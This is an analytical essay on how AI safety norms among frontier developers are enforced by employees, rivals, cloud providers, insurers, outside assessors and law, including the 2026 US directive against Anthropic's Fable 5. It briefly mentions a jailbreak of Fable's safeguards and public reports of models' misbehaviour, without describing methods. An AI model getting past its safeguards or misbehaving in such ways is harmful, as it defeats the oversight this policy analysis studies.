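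*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. It also had some support from management. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). About five weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes as a major advance in science, coding and cybersecurity. The launch did not break any promise in the statement, but it shows how little the statement constrained anyone.

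Employees have reasons not to go further. Those who own shares in their company would lose money if it fell behind. Those who resign in protest may strengthen a less careful rival, and the signatories acknowledged that no developer could realistically step back alone. A threat to leave also works only if many people make it, because a large company can replace one researcher.

A single employee can do more by revealing a test result or an accident that the company has hidden. Such revelations matter most for disclosure norms, but the employee risks losing their job and may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

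### Rival developers

Developers can test a rival's public models, recruit its unhappy staff and criticise it openly. People at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI when it launched Grok 4 without a system card.

AI developers already share some information about misconduct. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Through it, developers tell one another about distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer that learns how copiers operate can then watch for similar accounts on its own service, much as comedians watch for stolen jokes, and close them.

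The forum's work on distillation is weak evidence that its members would punish one another over safety. A developer that blocks others from copying its model is protecting its own product, and the main suspects are Chinese competitors outside the forum. Reporting a fellow member for hiding a dangerous test result would be harder, because the reporter would damage a useful relationship and might invite scrutiny of its own record.

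Competition law often prevents trade associations from penalising members, which King and Lenox give as one reason the chemical association was lenient. If several developers agreed to boycott a competitor, they would have to persuade a court that safety was their real motive. One developer can criticise another without that legal risk, although the public may suspect that it only wants the other's customers.

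### Hosts, publishers, customers and insurers

Websites that host models have some power to punish a developer, because they can refuse to distribute its model. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board, but people could still find copies elsewhere. A host can make a model harder to find and deny its maker some prestige, but it can't undo the release. Hosts also compete for users, many of whom value openness, so they may be reluctant to remove models.

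A cloud provider could do more damage, since a developer without its own data centres can't train or sell a large model if nobody will rent it processors. In 2019, however, Google gave free computing to people copying GPT-2. The largest providers now have even less reason to enforce norms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models, so they would lose revenue by cutting Anthropic off. Google also develops its own leading models and is unlikely to withhold processors from its own developers.

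Conferences and journals can reject papers, though NeurIPS rarely did so on ethical grounds. Rejection also harms a company less than it harms a university researcher, because the company can post the paper on its own website and still get plenty of attention.

Customers control the revenue, but most of them don't know or care whether a company has broken a norm, much as comedy audiences seldom know or care whether a joke is stolen. A business that switches to a worse model bears the whole burden of switching, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer industry. Google, OpenAI and xAI all kept selling models that they had launched with late or missing system cards, so they could evidently tolerate any loss of customers.

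Insurers were effective in nuclear power because they could see each plant's grade and would have had to pay for damage there. An insurer of AI developers would need comparable grades and customers who worried about paying for accidents. But much of the harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on strangers, and a developer has little reason to insure against losses that nobody can make it pay for.

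### Outside assessors

Outside assessors could supply the grades that insurers lack. OpenAI used to keep considerable control over what the public learned from outside assessors. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and reported their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant".

METR had more independence when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists some of the unpublished evidence METR considered, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards and committed to publishing another review if the revisions materially affected its opinion.

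Anthropic and OpenAI both gave assessors more internal access in autumn 2026. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
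| Freedom to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can change | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's arrangement gives METR the better chance of finding something unexpected, because an assessor with an agreed scope may never see a problem outside it. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations, which makes it harder for the company to influence them all. An assessor can refuse a request for delay, but may find it awkward to do so if it hopes to be invited back.

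These arrangements make breaches easier to detect, but they don't punish anyone. An assessor can publish a critical report or resign, but it can't fine the company or stop a launch. In the formula for repeated games, assessors raise the chance of detection, p, but don't change the offender's loss, L. This helps most with hidden test results and incidents, but it doesn't help when the gain from a breach is far larger than the sanction.

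INPO's experience also suggests that publicity can make assessors timid. It originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees found the wording of these reports restrained, because chief executives were nervous about who might read them. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and its president said this made discussions more candid. INPO still had leverage, because the insurer could see its grades and the NRC heard about serious problems. AI assessors that kept their findings private would have no comparable backing, so they need to publish, even though companies may press them to soften what they write.

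### Who could act alone?

Most possible enforcers of AI norms can act alone, as a security researcher can, but they need help to impose a serious penalty on a company.

| Enforcer | What one can do alone | What takes others |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Reveal a hidden result | Threaten the company with a serious loss of staff |
| Rival developer | Test and criticise a public model | Isolate the offender |
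| Hosting site | Remove a model | Keep copies off other sites |
| Cloud provider | Stop serving a developer | Stop it from moving to another provider |
| Conference or journal | Reject a paper | Keep the work from being read |
| Customer | Cancel a contract | Cause a loss that the company notices |
| Insurer | Raise a premium | Leave the company without cover |
| Assessor | Publish a finding | Make the company pay for it |

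A cloud provider comes closest to being able to punish a developer severely on its own, by cutting off access to processors, at least when the developer is small and can't quickly find them elsewhere. But it is also among the least likely to do so, because it profits from the developer's growth.

Employees and assessors are more like security researchers, because they may know something the company wants to keep quiet. But security researchers usually find flaws from outside and don't depend on the vendor, while employees depend on the company for their salaries and assessors depend on it for access.

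Publication also affects AI developers less than software vendors. A report that a developer ignored its own safety rules gives attackers nothing to use, and it does the developer little harm unless staff, customers or a government act on it.

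## How much of the observed compliance is due to law?

A government can take a model off the market, which assessors and rivals can't do. A developer that behaves well may therefore fear a regulator or a lawsuit more than its peers' disapproval. Legal scholars use the term "shadow of the law" for the influence of possible legal action on behaviour that looks voluntary.

The formula for repeated games shows why this influence is hard to measure. Let q be the chance of a legal penalty and F its size. A developer that thinks only about its own gains and losses will now comply if

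G ≤ p · δL / (1 − δ) + q · F

In the earlier example, the company's peers could inflict an expected loss of 9.3. If the law adds an expected loss of 60 and the company would gain 50 by breaking the rule, it complies only because of the law. If it would gain only 5, either threat alone would be enough to make it comply. Outsiders see the same compliance in both cases.

### Telling the causes apart

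Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, before any federal order on the subject, so the order can't have caused the restriction. But companies also respond to laws they expect. Those that made promises to the White House in 2023 were dealing with a government that could have regulated them instead.

Another clue, though a limited one, is whether a developer follows a rule where no law requires it. A developer that has already written a system card for Californian regulators can show it to everyone else with no extra work. Small developers are a better test because California's strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that publishes a safety framework has some other reason to do so.

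The most useful evidence is what developers do after a legal threat recedes. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government. The European Union's duties did not start until that August. Between March and July, Google, OpenAI and xAI each launched a model with a late or missing system card. This is only a rough test, because the rescinded rule concerned reports to the government, not public cards. It suggests that the custom of publishing system cards could survive without a legal threat, but that companies followed it less strictly than they might have followed a law.

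### Washington in the summer of 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. *Policy Pulse* reports that the tests cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, with the models' safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI and Anthropic already had partnerships with the centre, and all of these arrangements were voluntary.

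On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told several agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", a label the NSA's director would assign using classified tests of cyber ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

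An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks secured the shorter period and the voluntary terms, while some officials pushed to make the review mandatory.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. But this assurance doesn't take away the powers that agencies have under other laws.

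The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to deny two newly launched models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The models were Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos models with added safeguards, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

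The letter did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Applying this standard to everyone, Anthropic argued, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". According to the company, the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but taking part in this voluntary testing did not protect the company from the directive.

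The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department told Anthropic it needed an export licence under a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the requirement to foreigners everywhere. Export rules cover the release of technology, and Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or code. The department could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on those answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive, but the department lifted the directive a week later.

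While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) says the government approved each one. OpenAI gave Roytburg and Nolan a milder account, in which it shared names and the government gave feedback.

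OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making such a process "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and people who defend computer systems. OpenAI said it had agreed to the process because cooperation seemed the surest way to get to a broad release within weeks.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in stages. A letter of 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, but *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) notes that it did not mention any change for Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. The commerce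 secretary said he could restore the controls if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, after CAISI ran more tests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the government had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

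### What did "voluntary" mean?

Calling a company's act voluntary can mean that no law requires it, that refusing carries no penalty, or that the company would have done it anyway. The official was right about GPT-5.6 in the first sense, since OpenAI was answering a request.

Whether OpenAI could have refused without a penalty is much less clear. Two weeks earlier, the government had shown that it could take Anthropic's best models offline with one letter. It could also apply pressure in other ways, as when the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after contract talks broke down. Still, OpenAI may have been willing to cooperate. Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before the directive to Anthropic.

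OpenAI would not have limited the launch on its own. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of what a company would otherwise have done, and this evidence suggests that the government caused the change.

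The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, concludes that the programme is voluntary "in name only". Critics with other political views agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as a de facto preapproval regime, and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had joined OpenAI by July, complained of an informal licensing system without consistent rules.

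A licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal, and this one had neither. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory preclearance without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress. But the pressure could still work despite its weak legal basis, because a company with a model to sell might prefer a few weeks' delay to a long court case, even one it expected to win.

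Less is known about what has happened since July, because the framework is secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models. This exemption would leave out some of the developers whose releases cannot be reversed.

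The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered. When a developer now delays or restricts a model, outsiders cannot check whether it is following the framework or its own judgement.

### How customs became duties

Other laws are easier to examine. Their drafters took many of the rules from what leading developers and security researchers were already doing.

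| Law | Existing practice | What the law adds | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and system cards | A duty to publish both, follow the framework, and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
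| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Safety tests, security measures and risk assessments | A duty to carry these out and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | A duty to report flaws that attackers are already using | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

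A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework that sets risk levels in advance and a report on each model, much as the leading companies' own policies required. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

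The European penalties are much heavier than the American ones. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million under the AI Act. California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, which is unlikely to outweigh the gain from an important launch.

SB 53 also leaves the content of a safety framework largely to the company that writes it. A large developer must follow its framework, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That rule would not stop a company from dropping a promise to pause development, as Anthropic did in February.

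State rules may not last either. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported on a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. Project Zero gives vendors seven days in the same situation before it tells the public. The law sets a shorter deadline, which applies even if no researcher can threaten publication. But the report goes to government bodies, so customers may still have to wait for the vendor or a researcher to tell them.

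These dates make it possible to say something about cause, though only roughly.

| Conduct | Legal pressure at the time | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Security researchers' disclosure deadlines | Mostly against the researchers | A norm |
| System cards before August 2025 | No law required a public card | Mainly custom, perhaps with a wish to forestall regulation |
| System cards in 2026 | SB 53 and the EU AI Act | Law would be enough for the largest developers |
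| Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Talks with officials, but no known order or request | Mainly the company's own judgement |
| GPT-5.6's limited preview | A government request, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic | The government |
| Public reports of models' misbehaviour, July to October 2026 | Attention from Congress and the White House, and a state duty limited to grave incidents | Mixed |

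Disclosure deadlines are the clearest case of a norm because they spread while the law, if anything, hindered the people enforcing them. No AI norm has comparable evidence behind it. System cards come closest, but publishing them is no longer purely voluntary, so nobody can now observe whether the custom would have lasted without a legal duty.

### Broken promises and reasonable care

The law can also enforce a norm that no statute mentions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against companies for deceptive practices. No law required most websites to publish a privacy policy in the 1990s, but once a company published one, the FTC treated breaking it as deception. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated an earlier settlement about its privacy promises.

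A developer that advertised safety tests it never ran could face a similar case. The agency would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. SB 53 goes further by forbidding large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Investors may also bring lawsuits, since Anthropic has filed confidentially to go public and shareholders can sue over misleading statements.

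The threat of a deception case makes existing promises more reliable but may discourage companies from making new ones, because only a company that has made a promise can break it. Lawyers have good reason to prefer "we would consider pausing" to "we will pause", and a developer that promises nothing is the least exposed to such a case.

Someone harmed by a model could sue its developer for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care, even if the developer had promised nothing. A court would consider, among other things, what other developers do. If all the leading companies test for help with biological weapons before a launch, one that skips the test will have trouble explaining why. A custom that began without legal force can thus become part of what counts as reasonable care.

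However, a company can't escape liability just by doing what everyone else does. In 1928 two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap precaution.

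Negligence law would work less well for AI than for tugboats. A victim would have to trace the harm to a particular model, and then show that the developer should be liable for a crime that somebody else committed with it. Developers may also hesitate to adopt an expensive safeguard if they expect courts to require it of everyone later. Negligence suits would probably work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, where the losses could exceed everything the developer owns.

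### When rivals may not punish each other

Comedians can refuse to share a bill with a joke thief, but companies that organise a boycott may break competition law. In the 1930s, American dress designers, whose designs copyright did not protect, formed the Fashion Originators' Guild and refused to supply shops that sold copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops and kept a list of offenders. This third-party punishment was effective, but in 1941 the Supreme Court ruled it an illegal restraint of trade, despite the designers' argument that they were only stopping piracy.

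Safety is not a reliable defence either. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that such competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that a profession cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers that agreed to delay their models on safety grounds would be making a rather similar argument.

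The engineers' rule directly suppressed price competition, and a court might be more lenient towards a shared testing standard that left each company free to set prices and launch dates. But *Policy Pulse* summarises an argument in ProMarket that even Project Glasswing, which is cooperation on defence, might violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, by sharing information and excluding other companies. No court has tested that argument, and the same newsletter reports that Ireland's cybersecurity agency called the limited release "responsible".

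Developers can lower the antitrust risk by acting separately. A company can announce its own conditional promise, as Anthropic has done, without its rivals' agreement. But the more explicitly companies coordinate their promises, the more these resemble an agreement, and pacing AI development calls for explicit coordination. Congress could exempt specified safety agreements from antitrust law, or make them unnecessary by imposing the limit itself.

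### Law as support and as replacement

Government pressure can provide the penalty that norms among AI developers lack. If the government restricts every company with a sufficiently dangerous model, no company has to hold back alone. In June the government restrained Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other, but its pressure did not reach developers in other countries or model weights that people had already downloaded.

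Law can also weaken a norm by changing what people think a rule is for. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes an experiment in which six Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for extra time. Late arrivals stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A developer could likewise come to treat a $1 million penalty as the price of skipping a report, although its managers may never have felt the guilt that the fine removed for parents.

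Displacement is more direct when officials take over a job and stop doing it in public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, replying that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", but it cited the same Journal report and so doesn't corroborate it.

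CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any such pause was incomplete or short. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, however, so it is unclear whether CAISI could still publish results about American models. *Policy Pulse* observed in late June that the British institute was still publishing detailed evaluations while assessment in the United States was moving into a classified framework.

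Secrecy of this kind removes evidence that informal enforcers need. The Fable directive may also have made developers more cautious about disclosure. If the government withdraws a model over a narrow jailbreak, a company that finds one in its own model has a reason to keep quiet about it, and competitors have a reason to look for jailbreaks in that company's models.

Anthropic accepted in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress similarly asks for a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It describes two bills then before Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Such a law would coerce developers more openly than the present framework does, but it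 would also give their peers and assessors a public rule to judge them by.
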